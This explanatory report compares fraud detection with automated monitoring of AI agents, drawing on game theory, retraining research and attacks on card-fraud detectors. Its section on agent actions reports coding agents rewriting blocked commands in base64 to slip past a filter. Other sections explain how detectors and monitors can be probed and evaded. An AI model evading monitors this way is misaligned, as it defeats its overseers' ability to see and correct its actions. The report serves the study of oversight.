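# What the contest between AI fraudsters and AI fraud detectors shows about using AI to oversee AI

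## How fraud detection and AI oversight work

Fraud detection means finding the few payments, messages or accounts used for crime among the many that are not. Banks, card processors, email providers and social networks have used machine learning for the first pass for decades. A model, called the detector, scores each case, and staff review a small part of what it flags. Fraudsters are an adaptive adversary, meaning that they notice what the detector stops and try something else. Many now use AI themselves, for instance to generate a fake face for an online identity check.

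AI oversight is newer than fraud detection but works similarly. Companies let AI agents (language models that can run commands and operate software) work for long stretches with nobody watching. A second AI system, the monitor, then scores or reviews what the agent did. This is called automated oversight when AI systems do most of the checking of other AI systems. The longer history of fraud detection may show in advance whether the contest between agents and monitors will stabilize, and how a monitor that does well in tests can later do badly in use.

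### One card payment

Suppose a thief buys a €400 phone online with a stolen card number. The card processor receives the payment as a row of numbers, called features. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a fraud detection system at the payment company Worldline that uses 32 features per transaction, such as the amount and the terminal. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that detectors usually also use the card's history, because a purchase that is ordinary for one customer may be very odd for another.

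The detector uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the payment is fraudulent, which is called the score. The processor also needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks a payment or sends it for review. If it blocks the payment, the purchase fails immediately. Sending the payment for review creates an alert, which waits in a queue for a human investigator, and the shop may have sent the phone by the time anyone looks.

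Worldline's system raises 100 alerts a day because that is how many the investigators can handle, so each day's threshold is in effect the score of the hundredth-riskiest payment. The same phone purchase could trigger an alert on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy day in December.

An investigator who gets the alert asks the cardholder whether the purchase was genuine. The answer becomes the payment's label, fraud or not fraud. If nobody investigates a payment, the bank learns the truth later or never. The cardholder may find the phone on a statement weeks afterwards and dispute it. The bank then reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The time between a decision and learning whether it was right is called the label delay. The bank also learns the truth only for some cases, a problem called selective labels, and a payment that it blocked can never produce a chargeback.

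Then the processor retrains the detector. For spotting fraudulent cards, Carcillo and colleagues use two models and average them:

score = w × (delayed model) + (1 − w) × (feedback model)

The delayed model learns from old transactions whose status is reasonably certain. The feedback model learns only from recent alerts that investigators have answered. It has far less data, but the data are recent, which helps against concept drift, the change over time that makes a trained model less accurate. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much each model counts.

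The 100 daily alerts are both the service the processor pays for and the main source of new training data. If investigators see only the riskiest-looking payments, the detector learns little about the rest. Carcillo and colleagues consider giving some of the 100 places to payments chosen for what they might teach the detector. Each place given up probably means one fewer fraud caught that day, and they judge that picking every case at random would be unworkable in a real system. Another method, which uses none of the 100 places, is to label some unchecked payments as genuine. Only about 0.2% of transactions in their data are fraudulent, so that label is nearly always right.

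### One action by an AI agent

OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents its own staff use, and has found agents encoding commands to get around monitoring. For example, if a filter blocks a command while an agent is repairing software, the agent might rewrite the command in base64, an encoding that turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, which the filter doesn't detect.

All of this goes into a log. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor sees the messages from the user, the developer and the assistant, the calls to software tools and what the tools returned. It also sees the chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. A bank has no such record of a fraudster's reasoning, so here the AI monitor has much more to go on than a fraud detector.

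The monitor is also a language model. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor reads the log and grades the run by severity, and this grade serves the same purpose as the fraud score. Cases with higher grades go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A reviewer has to work out whether the agent misbehaved, the monitor misread something innocent, or a colleague planted the case as a test.

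Once a case is confirmed, the operator can stop the agent or take away its access. Sometimes the instructions are part of the cause. IT Brief UK reported one case in which the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged the bad behaviour. OpenAI rewrote the prompt, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. The log of a confirmed case can also help improve the monitor, as an investigator's answer helps improve a fraud detector.

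OpenAI's monitor checked actions after they had run, so the encoded command would already have run when the reviewer opened the case. The company planned to move towards judging actions before they execute. This is like a card issuer declining a payment at the till instead of phoning the customer afterwards.

| | Fraud detection | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who the opponent is | People who want money and change methods when blocked | Possibly the AI agent, which may be the same model as the monitor. Often there is no opponent, only an agent too eager to finish its task |
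| What is observed | Features of the payment and the card's history | The log of messages, commands and outputs, sometimes with the agent's written reasoning |
| Where the truth comes from | The cardholder's answer to an investigator, or a later chargeback | A human reviewer's reading of the log, or tests that staff planted |
| What a miss costs | Usually about the amount of the payment | Anything from nothing to leaked files or sabotage, with no common unit |

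The third row may matter most. A cardholder who loses €400 has a reason to look for the loss and report it, but when a monitor passes an agent's harmful action, there may be no one with a reason to do the same.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraudulent or harmful. Recall is the share of these bad cases that the detector flags. A false positive is a legitimate case that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, so for an investigator it measures the quality of the queue.

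If 0.1% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 900 of the 1,000 frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alerts are for legitimate payments. A team that checks 100 alerts a day, as at Worldline, would need 109 days to get through all 10,890.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

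precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. If the detector in the example caught every fraud, precision would rise only to about 9%. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, precision would rise to about 47%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is close to useless here. The detector in the example is 99.0% accurate, but one that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate and catches no fraud. This is why Carcillo and colleagues measure their system by precision among the cards at the top of the daily list.

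The base rate of serious harm may be much lower for AI agents, though nobody knows what it is. If one run in 100,000 were harmful, the same detector would produce 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones in ten million runs. OpenAI's monitor clearly produces fewer false alerts than that. In about five months it checked tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations drew a moderate alert, a rate of at most about one in 10,000. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. No conversation drew the highest grade, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

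Those figures are weak evidence about recall, because nobody has counted the bad runs that the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything its employees reported independently. That is reassuring about misbehaviour that employees notice, but an agent that hid what it was doing would presumably be reported less often.

### Why fraud serves as a preview

The case for learning from fraud rests partly on its long history and partly on who the opponents are. Much research on attacks against machine learning concerns image recognition, where a researcher can alter a picture almost freely and the model under attack does not change. Lunghi and colleagues describe how payment fraud differs. A fraudster has to send a valid transaction, and its amount cannot be negative. Features that combine several transactions depend on the account's earlier transactions, which the fraudster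 cannot change. The detector also keeps changing because the processor updates it to follow customers' habits.

Lunghi and colleagues also describe how a fraudster might learn by brute force which transactions a detector classifies as genuine. The fraudster obtains a number of cards, makes many purchases with them and sees which are approved. Some cards are lost in the process, but with enough of them the fraudster may still learn how to get past a detector that is not very good. The researchers argue that corrupting the training data is harder, because a processor handles so many transactions that even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough to matter.

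A monitored AI agent's ability to probe in this way depends on whether it can see which of its actions drew an alert, and whether anything carries over from one run to the next. The evidence from fraud is about opponents who do get that feedback.

Fraud can also be measured by the money lost. Lunghi and colleagues cite global payment fraud losses of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. These totals are a poor measure of how well detectors work, since people also made many more electronic payments in 2020 than in 2011.

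Fraud teams can also calculate where to set the threshold, because they can measure costs and savings in money. Suppose that checking an alert costs €5 and catching a fraud saves €100. Checking the 10,890 alerts in the example then costs €54,450 and saves €90,000, so the alerts are worth checking even at a precision of 8%. An operator of AI agents can calculate the cost of checking alerts in the same way. Calculating the savings requires a price for each miss, and the harms that worry people most have no such price.

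### The Hong Kong trials

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has applied the phrase "A.I. versus A.I." to both fraud detection and AI oversight from the start. Since early 2025 it has run a sandbox, a controlled environment in which banks try out generative AI. When it opened the second round that April, the HKMA (2025) said it wanted to explore this idea and encouraged banks to use AI in their second and third lines of defence. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who check the risks that business units take, and the third is internal audit. The initiative also included a workshop on deepfake scams.

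In October 2025 the HKMA selected 27 use cases, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners, from more than 60 proposals for trials starting in early 2026 (HKMA, 2025). In some, AI would check the quality of other AI's output. In others, banks would use AI to attack their own defences with simulated deepfake fraud.

The HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) describe a first-round team that further trained a small model on old fraud-investigation reports. The model was as accurate on that work as a much larger general model and needed far less computing power.

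The technical tests of the second round are over. In its summary of 15 October 2026, the HKMA described the results as positive and said that more than 60% of the use cases explored AI agents, but it gave no error rates (卢, 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*).

Ping An Digital Bank did publish an accuracy figure for a platform it tested, which examines the selfies customers send to prove their identity and flags faces that look forged. LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026), a reprint of the bank's press release, puts detection accuracy at over 96%. The release does not give separate figures for recall and false positives, or say whether anyone adapted the fakes to get past the platform. The bank's partner in the test, OneConnect, belongs to the same Ping An group.

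According to 千龙网's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试* (2026), a promotional article for OneConnect, the company's anti-fraud technology has handled more than 90 million checks in mainland China and stopped over 20,000 attacks. That suggests a rough base rate of one attack in 4,500 checks. If the technology flagged 4% of genuine selfies, 90 million checks would produce around 3.6 million false alerts. The true false-positive rate may be far lower than 4%, but it can't be worked out from the "over 96%" figure. The article also claims the platform has a defence rate above 99%, again without giving a false-positive rate.

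HSBC tested a tool against deepfakes as well. 信報's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, calls the trial a success and gives no figures.

The oversight work is planned but has no results yet. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, from August 2026, announces a further 36 use cases with 30 financial institutions. Some will examine how AI can provide "dynamic oversight" of the actions of other AI applications. Trials are due to start later in the year.

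In the most concrete entry, Hang Seng Bank will test an "AI judge" that reviews a chatbot's answer before the customer sees it, according to 信報's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. The bank explains "A.I. vs A.I." as one AI system reviewing, questioning and verifying the output of another. This is a mild form of automated oversight. Unlike a deepfake's maker, the chatbot has no stake in fooling the system that checks it, though its answers may be wrong or rude.

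Among published work, the HKMA's documents come closest to pairing fraud defence with AI oversight. They present both as uses of one idea but do not address whether experience with fraud defence predicts anything about AI oversight. Lunghi and colleagues make a careful comparison, but between fraud detection and other targets of attack, such as image recognition. No known study tests the whole comparison between fraud detection and AI oversight.

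## Theory: games between a detector and an adversary that adapts

To study whether a detector and its opponents can reach a stable state, researchers model the contest as a game in which each side chooses a strategy and gets a payoff that depends on both choices. The game is in equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Some of these games settle into an equilibrium and others cycle indefinitely, and fairly small changes in the assumptions can turn one kind into the other.

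### The cheapest disguise

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wrote down one of the first formal versions of the game and tested it on email spam. The owner of a spam filter gains 1 point for every message the filter sorts correctly, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message the filter blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, but loses points for changing it. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, and loses 1 point for each. The spammer will therefore add up to 20 words to a message, and won't disguise one that needs more.

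The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

Suppose a message is 3 points above the threshold. Adding "syntax" would lower the total by 1.5, "conference" by 1.2 and "workshop" by 0.8. Adding all three puts the message 0.5 points below the threshold at a cost of 3, so the spammer's net gain is 17. If every word costs the same, the cheapest disguise is to start with the words that lower the total most. Finding the cheapest combination is hard in general when costs differ, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast approximate method.

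The filter's owner can reply by working out what the spammer would do to every possible spam message. For each message that arrives, the owner asks which originals the spammer would have turned into it:

P(this message arrives, given spam) = sum of P(original, given spam) over all originals that would end up as this message

An original that the spammer would send unchanged counts towards its own total. The filter blocks the message if the result is large compared with the chance that a legitimate sender wrote it. A message now looks suspicious if it sits just below the old threshold and has "syntax", "conference" and "workshop" added at the end.

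Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filters missed this many of the 481:

| What the spammer does | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the message unchanged | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words, each at the same price | 481 | 93 |
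| Adds words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once the spammer added words, the plain filter missed every spam message. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, one fewer than the plain filter had missed before the spammer disguised any messages. Synonyms were a weaker disguise, probably because most words have few of them, but the adversary-aware filter had more trouble with synonyms than with added words.

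In the word-adding test, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the plain filter blocked two. A spammer who follows the plan always disguises a message when doing so is easy. So if a message looks somewhat like spam, and a few extra words would have made it look legitimate, it probably came from a legitimate sender, and the filter lets it through.

But a spammer who stopped using disguises would then get through too. The filter is the best reply to one particular strategy, and once the owner switches it on, the spammer can do better with a different one.

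### Why the repeated game never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also repeated the game over many rounds. In each round the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest decisions and found the disguise against it that took the least effort, and then the filter adapted. In the word-adding game the filter's performance alternated between two values and never reached an equilibrium.

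This happens because a word that disguises spam stops working once spammers use it widely, then works again after they drop it. At first "syntax" rarely occurs in spam, so spammers add it to all their messages. The next model trains on spam full of "syntax" and no longer treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, so spammers switch to other words. The model after that trains on spam without "syntax" and treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail again, so spammers go back to it.

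A contest can go on forever while one side does reasonably well throughout. The adversary-aware filter still worked despite the cycling, and it did clearly better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

The result depends on some strong simplifications:

- The spammer goes on treating the filter as naive Bayes, although the filter in use is the more complicated adversary-aware one. Dalvi and colleagues defend this by showing that the two performed very similarly.
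- The spammer can only add words. Nobody can leave the circle by inventing a new trick.
- Both sides react only to the latest round. A model trained on several rounds of mail would presumably still count "syntax" as suspicious, which might dampen the swings.

The researchers also state that an equilibrium always exists in one restricted version of the game, where each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. Computing it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side would know in practice.

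### Randomised thresholds

Dalvi's players each reply to the other's last move. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked instead for a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. In their game an attacker chooses a kind of attack, v, which brings a reward R(v). If the defender flags the attack, the attacker also pays a detection cost, c:

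attacker's payoff = R(v) − c if flagged, and R(v) if not

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays for every false alarm on an ordinary user.

In most versions of this game no fixed rule is stable. If the defender always flags attacks worth 10 or more, the attacker will choose one worth 9, and if the attacker then always chooses that attack, the defender can flag it every time. At equilibrium both sides act partly at random. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag any behaviour that would earn an attacker at least a certain amount. The defender picks the threshold at random. A large fraud is above more of the possible thresholds than a small one, so the defender flags it more often.

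Suppose there are two possible frauds, with rewards 10 and 4, and the detection cost is 12. If the defender never flags the smaller fraud, the attacker can always have 4. The larger one is worth 10 − 12 × q, where q is the probability that the defender flags it. The two are equal when q is 0.5:

10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4

If the defender flags the larger fraud only 40% of the time and never flags the smaller one, the larger fraud is worth 5.2 to an attacker and the smaller one 4, so every attacker chooses the larger. At 60% the larger fraud is worth only 2.8, so no attacker chooses it, and the defender raises false alarms without catching anyone. To leave attackers indifferent, the defender must flag the larger fraud 50 percentage points more often than the smaller one. This gap is the difference in rewards divided by the detection cost, (10 − 4) / 12, and it stays the same if the defender also flags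 the smaller fraud some of the time.

The defender's costs determine the attacker's mix. Suppose one user in 100 is an attacker, a false alarm costs 0.2, and a fifth of ordinary users behave in a way that looks like the larger fraud. There are 99 ordinary users for each attacker, so flagging that behaviour costs 99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.96 in false alarms per attacker. The defender gains 12 times the share of attackers who choose the larger fraud. The gain equals the cost when that share is 33%. If attackers chose the larger fraud more often, the defender would flag the behaviour every time.

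If only one ordinary user in 100 behaved that way, the attackers' share would fall to under 2%. The attacker imitates normal behaviour by choosing each of the most rewarding attacks mostly in proportion to how often ordinary users do something similar. It doesn't use attacks whose reward is too small.

A less intuitive result is that the defender should sometimes let even the most profitable attack through, no matter how rarely ordinary users behave that way. In the example, if the defender flagged the larger fraud every time, attackers would abandon it, and the defender would then have a reason to stop flagging it.

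Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated what happens when the defender adds a new signal. An attacker on a computer network wanted to reach a valuable server. The defender at first watched only how often each user connected to the server, then also started watching how many of the user's other connections failed. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the second signal, and fell when the attacker found out and adjusted. With both sides fully informed, the defender still did better than with one signal, but the gain was much smaller than at first.

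That is a small model of evaluation decay, the growing gap between a detector's test score and its real performance as conditions or opponents change. Testing the new signal on old attacks would measure the early gain, but the detector's owner would keep only part of it.

The equilibrium is useful in practice because the defender's random thresholds guarantee a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker is irrational or runs an old script.

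The model's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say this suits malicious phone apps, which have usually earned some money by the time an app store removes them, but not ordinary spam filtering, where a blocked message earns nothing. The assumption often fails for card fraud too, because if the processor blocks the €400 phone purchase, the thief gets no phone.

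Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the fixed reward "unreasonable" for bank fraud and allow any gain or loss for each outcome. They also allow several types of attacker with different aims, and the defender does not know which type is attacking. Randomising is still the best strategy.

As an illustration they use 284,807 real card transactions from 2013, replace the real frauds with an attacker who adapts, and look only at the amount. The attacker gains the amount, A, if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank flags it. The bank's best strategy is to make every large fraud equally attractive, with the same expected gain, G:

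probability of flagging = 1 − G / A, for amounts above G

If wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs the bank 0.6% of its amount, the bank flags payments of €700 about 90% of the time, so G is about €70. If a false alarm costs 7.4%, the bank flags them only about 10% of the time, and G rises to around €630. No bank would flag nine in ten of its €700 payments, genuine ones included, and Roussillon and Loiseau say that the setting is not meant for practical use. A real detector has many more features to help it tell genuine payments from fraudulent ones. But the example shows how much the attacker's income depends on what false alarms cost the bank.

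### When disguise costs nothing

The attacker's own costs matter just as much. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton argue in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that the contest can reach a steady state, where neither side finds another change worthwhile, because each change also hurts the side that makes it. For example, spammers sell less when they disguise their messages, and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail.

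In their game the attacker moves first and changes the bad cases. The defender sees the changed data and builds the best possible classifier for it. An undisguised bad case earns the attacker 1 if it passes, and disguise reduces this at some rate. The simulation gave the following average gains per bad case:

| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | No disguise | Costly disguise | Free disguise |
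|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ten times as high | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

"Costly" here means the lower of the two non-zero rates that Kantarcioglu and colleagues tried. Even this rate made disguise almost pointless. When disguise carried no penalty and false alarms carried a large one, the attacker got 98% of the maximum, because the defender's best choice was to let nearly everything pass. This outcome is still an equilibrium, so the game can be stable even when the detector is almost useless.

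Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that developers should choose features by how well they would work at equilibrium, after the attacker has adapted. An attacker can easily change the words in an email, but changing the network address it comes from is harder. A word-based filter might therefore score higher on a test set but be the worse choice once attackers adapt.

### Attackers who know only part of the detector

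In all of these games the attacker knows a lot about the detector. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge unrealistic and study an attacker who cannot look inside a filter but can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. This attacker resembles Lunghi and colleagues' fraudster, who has many stolen cards.

Such an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find one message that gets through and is still nearly as good at selling the product. Lowd and Meek prove that for filters that add up weights, such as naive Bayes, an attacker can find a disguise that weakens the sales pitch fairly little. The number of test messages this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, though it can still be large.

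They then simulated the attack on two spam filters trained on Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter, between 16% and 28% of attempts failed at the start because the attacker never found a useful first clue. In over half of the rest, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. Typical attempts took between about nine thousand and a few hundred thousand test messages.

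Secrecy therefore slows this kind of attacker but doesn't stop the attack. It may help more if each test uses up a stolen card, or if the answers are partly random, as with randomised thresholds. Lowd and Meek leave open how much random answers help. Their experiments used a filter that never changed, and they also ask whether what an attacker learns would still be useful against one that its owner retrains often.

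### When retraining converges

In practice, companies rarely solve for an equilibrium. They retrain the detector on recent data, as Worldline does, and see whether it keeps up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a lender that thinks an applicant is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also lists fraud detection as an example.

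In their framework, a model is a list of numbers called parameters, and each model brings about its own data once it is in use. Retraining means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on the data that the current model brought about. A model is stable if retraining gives back the same model. Whether repeated retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

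- **Sensitivity (ε)** measures how strongly the data react to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about are at most ε × d apart. The distance between data sets is the average distance that one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how abruptly the loss changes. If a data point or the parameters move by a distance d, the slope of the loss changes by at most β × d.
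- **Strong convexity (γ)** measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, there is one clear best model, and small changes in the data can't move it far.

Retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most ε × β / γ. If that factor is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the distance is left after ten rounds. The data may react to the model, but each reaction has to be smaller than the change that caused it.

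Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example that converges. A model predicts a biased coin, and each prediction makes itself slightly more true. Retraining then follows the rule

new parameter = μ + ε × old parameter

where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and closes in on μ / (1 − ε), or about 0.267.

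The stable model is not quite the best one. A parameter of 0.4 would have an average loss of 0.170, against about 0.179 for the stable model, because it makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining never reaches it, since each round treats the current data as fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model never contradict it.

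Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has no stable model. The outcome is always 1 if the parameter is below one half, and always 0 otherwise. In a fraud version, the parameter might be a bank's estimate of how likely a certain pattern of payments is to be fraud. While the estimate is low, the bank lets the pattern through, fraudsters use it, and every case is fraudulent. Retraining raises the estimate to 1, so the bank blocks the pattern, fraudsters drop it, and every remaining case is genuine. The next retraining lowers the estimate to 0, and the cycle repeats.

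When the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε, the strength of the reaction, is. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

They also used records of 18,357 real people to simulate loan applicants who adjust three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. A version that takes one small step per round also settled when reactions were weak, even though no setting met the condition that guarantees settling. The simulated reactions were gradual by design, so a slightly larger change in the model moved each applicant only slightly further.

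### An opponent who jumps

A fraudster who switches to another method may react abruptly to a small change in the detector. In the game with rewards 10 and 4, suppose that the defender never flags the smaller fraud and flags the larger one 49% of the time. The larger fraud is then worth 4.12, so every attacker chooses it. At 51% it is worth 3.88, so every attacker chooses the smaller one, which is worth 4. Any change that crosses 50%, even one of a hundredth of a percentage point, moves all of the fraud. No finite value of ε describes that response, so the guarantee for retraining no longer applies.

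Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why jumps matter with an argument from the 1950s about public forecasts. It can be drawn as a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. A forecast comes true wherever the outcome is on the diagonal. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right has to touch the diagonal somewhere, but a line with a jump in it can skip the diagonal.

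Real fraudsters have different skills and costs, so they probably wouldn't all switch at the same point. The total amount of each type of fraud might then change fairly smoothly, even though each fraudster switches abruptly. If many of them used the same AI tool, their switching points could be closer together, and the totals would change more abruptly.

An entirely new method also breaks the framework's assumption that the same model always leads to the same data, whenever it is used. If a bank goes back to last year's detector, fraudsters who have since learned to generate fake faces will still be able to do so.

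### Later work on retraining

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the speed of convergence found by Perdomo and colleagues is the best that anyone can guarantee when each model learns only from the latest data. Beyond the limit of the convergence guarantee, a stable model may not exist. In a related framework, training on the average of the last two data sets raised the limit on a similar ratio from 1 to about 1.155, which Khorsandi and colleagues call a modest improvement.

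*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes much further and makes no assumption about how the data react. The learner fits each model to all the data so far, then picks at random among the models it has trained. In the fraud pattern above, the successive estimates would be 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half.

This stability is weaker than it sounds. The mix of models is stable only in the sense that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mix produces. The fraudsters in the example still switch every round, and an estimate of one half is as uninformative as a coin toss. Randomising is used here for much the same reason as in the threshold game, because an opponent who can jump can counter any fixed rule.

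A company also has to deploy all those models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the number of deployments needed grows quickly with the precision required, and looks for ways to reduce it. For a bank, each extra deployment means another period of real losses.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that retraining can also converge to a poor model. In one example, the average and the spread of the data each rise by 0.5 when the model's parameter rises by 1, and the stable model that retraining reaches has twice the loss of the best model. If the number of cases per round is limited and doesn't grow, retraining never fully converges, because random error in each new sample keeps moving the model off the stable point. Kabra and Patel address the first problem by penalizing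 large parameters during retraining, and the second by penalizing large changes from the previous model.

Learners can stay close to equilibrium even if they make small errors each time they retrain. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several learners who retrain at the same time and affect one another's data, as banks that share a pool of fraudsters might. Suppose that perfect retraining would multiply the distance to equilibrium by α each round, with α below 1, and that each round adds an error of at most η. The learners then end up within η / (1 − α) of the equilibrium. This bound grows as α approaches 1 and the system nears instability. If η is 0.1, the bound is 0.2 when α is 0.5 and 1.0 when α is 0.9.

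*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about retraining by a learner who doesn't know how people react. Its upper limits on each successive model's error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds when people react strongly. The actual error may stay small as these limits grow, so the result weakens the guarantees without showing that the models get worse.

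### What each model has to assume

| Model | Costs | Knowledge | Repetition | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Every change to a message has a known price | The spammer knows the filter's weights, and the filter's owner knows the spammer's plan | One move each; the repeated word-adding game cycles | A good reply to one strategy, with no stability |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | The attacker keeps the reward when caught, and detection always costs the same | Both sides know all payoffs and how ordinary users behave | Each side chooses once | An equilibrium with random thresholds |
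| Roussillon and Loiseau | Gains and losses may differ for each attack | The defender knows which types of attacker exist, and can learn how common they are from data | Each side chooses once, or attackers reply to each new detector | An equilibrium with random flagging |
| Kantarcioglu and colleagues | Disguise may reduce the attacker's profit | Each side knows the other's payoffs, and the defender sees the changed data | Nobody moves again without something to gain | A steady state, possibly a bad one |
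| Lowd and Meek | Some disguises cost more than others | The attacker can only test messages | The filter never changes | No stability, only a limit on how hard evasion is |
| Perdomo and colleagues | No explicit costs, but reactions must be gradual | The learner need not know how opponents will react | The same model always brings about the same data | Convergence if ε < γ / β |

Perdomo and colleagues assume the least knowledge about the opponent, but they also assume that the learner gets correct labels for the current data before every retraining. A card processor can't meet that condition because of label delay and selective labels. It retrains partly on fraud committed in response to an older detector, which the basic guarantee does not cover.

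The games also assume that costs don't change. If a new tool makes disguise cheaper, the two sides have to find a new equilibrium. In Kantarcioglu and colleagues' simulation with equal error costs, making disguise free raised the attacker's gain from 0.20 to 0.50. A detector may therefore have been stable for years partly because evading it was expensive, and that cost can fall without any change in the detector.

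## Laboratory tests of detectors against machine-made attacks

Game models assume how much effort a disguise takes and how much each side knows. Laboratory tests replace some of those assumptions with working detectors and attack programs. Researchers have attacked card-fraud detectors with software that learns from each declined payment, and tested older deepfake and phishing detectors on newer fakes. Most detectors do far worse in these tests than their original scores suggested. How much worse depends on the type of detector, its training data and what the attacker can control.

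### Why image attacks fit payments badly

An attack on an image classifier may take thousands of tries. The attacker changes a picture slightly, sends it to the classifier, looks at the answer and tries again, until the classifier mislabels the picture even though a human can't see the change.

A fraudster who probes a bank's detector in this way risks losing a stolen card with every try. Lunghi and colleagues describe two further obstacles in their 2023 paper. The fraudster can't see some of the features the detector uses, such as the average number of recent frauds at a shop's payment terminal. Feedback is also unreliable, because an investigator can still block the card after a payment goes through.

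Earlier studies avoided some of these problems by giving the attacker more information. Carminati and colleagues (2018 and 2020) attacked BankSealer, a system that analyses online banking payments for fraud. In the 2020 study, the attacker trained a stand-in model on similar data, designed frauds that fooled it by changing only the time and amount of payments, and then tried them on the real system. But the attacker also had to know the victim's past transactions, which in practice means first getting malware onto the victim's device, and that is much harder than stealing a card number.

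Two studies from 2021 used other kinds of financial data. Cartella and colleagues adapted attacks on image models to tables of data, where an attacker can edit only some columns, and tested them on a fairly small set of German loan records. Fursov and colleagues found that adding a couple of transactions to a customer's history could fool deep-learning models that read it.

### An attacker that learns from declined payments

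Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, built an attacker that needs no malware and no data in advance. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly favours those that earn rewards. In each round the attacker gets a stolen card and makes one payment. It earns 1 point if the detector accepts the payment and nothing if the detector blocks it.

The attacker can set some features of the payment, such as the amount. It can see but not change others, such as the type of card. The rest, mostly the history of the customer and the payment terminal, may be hidden from it. The attacker doesn't try to make its payments look normal to a human, since investigators see only the few payments the detector flags.

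The researchers compared this attacker with a simpler one that imitates genuine payments. The imitator had at least 1,000 genuine payments to copy from, so it started with an advantage. Giving it more than 1,000 hardly helped.

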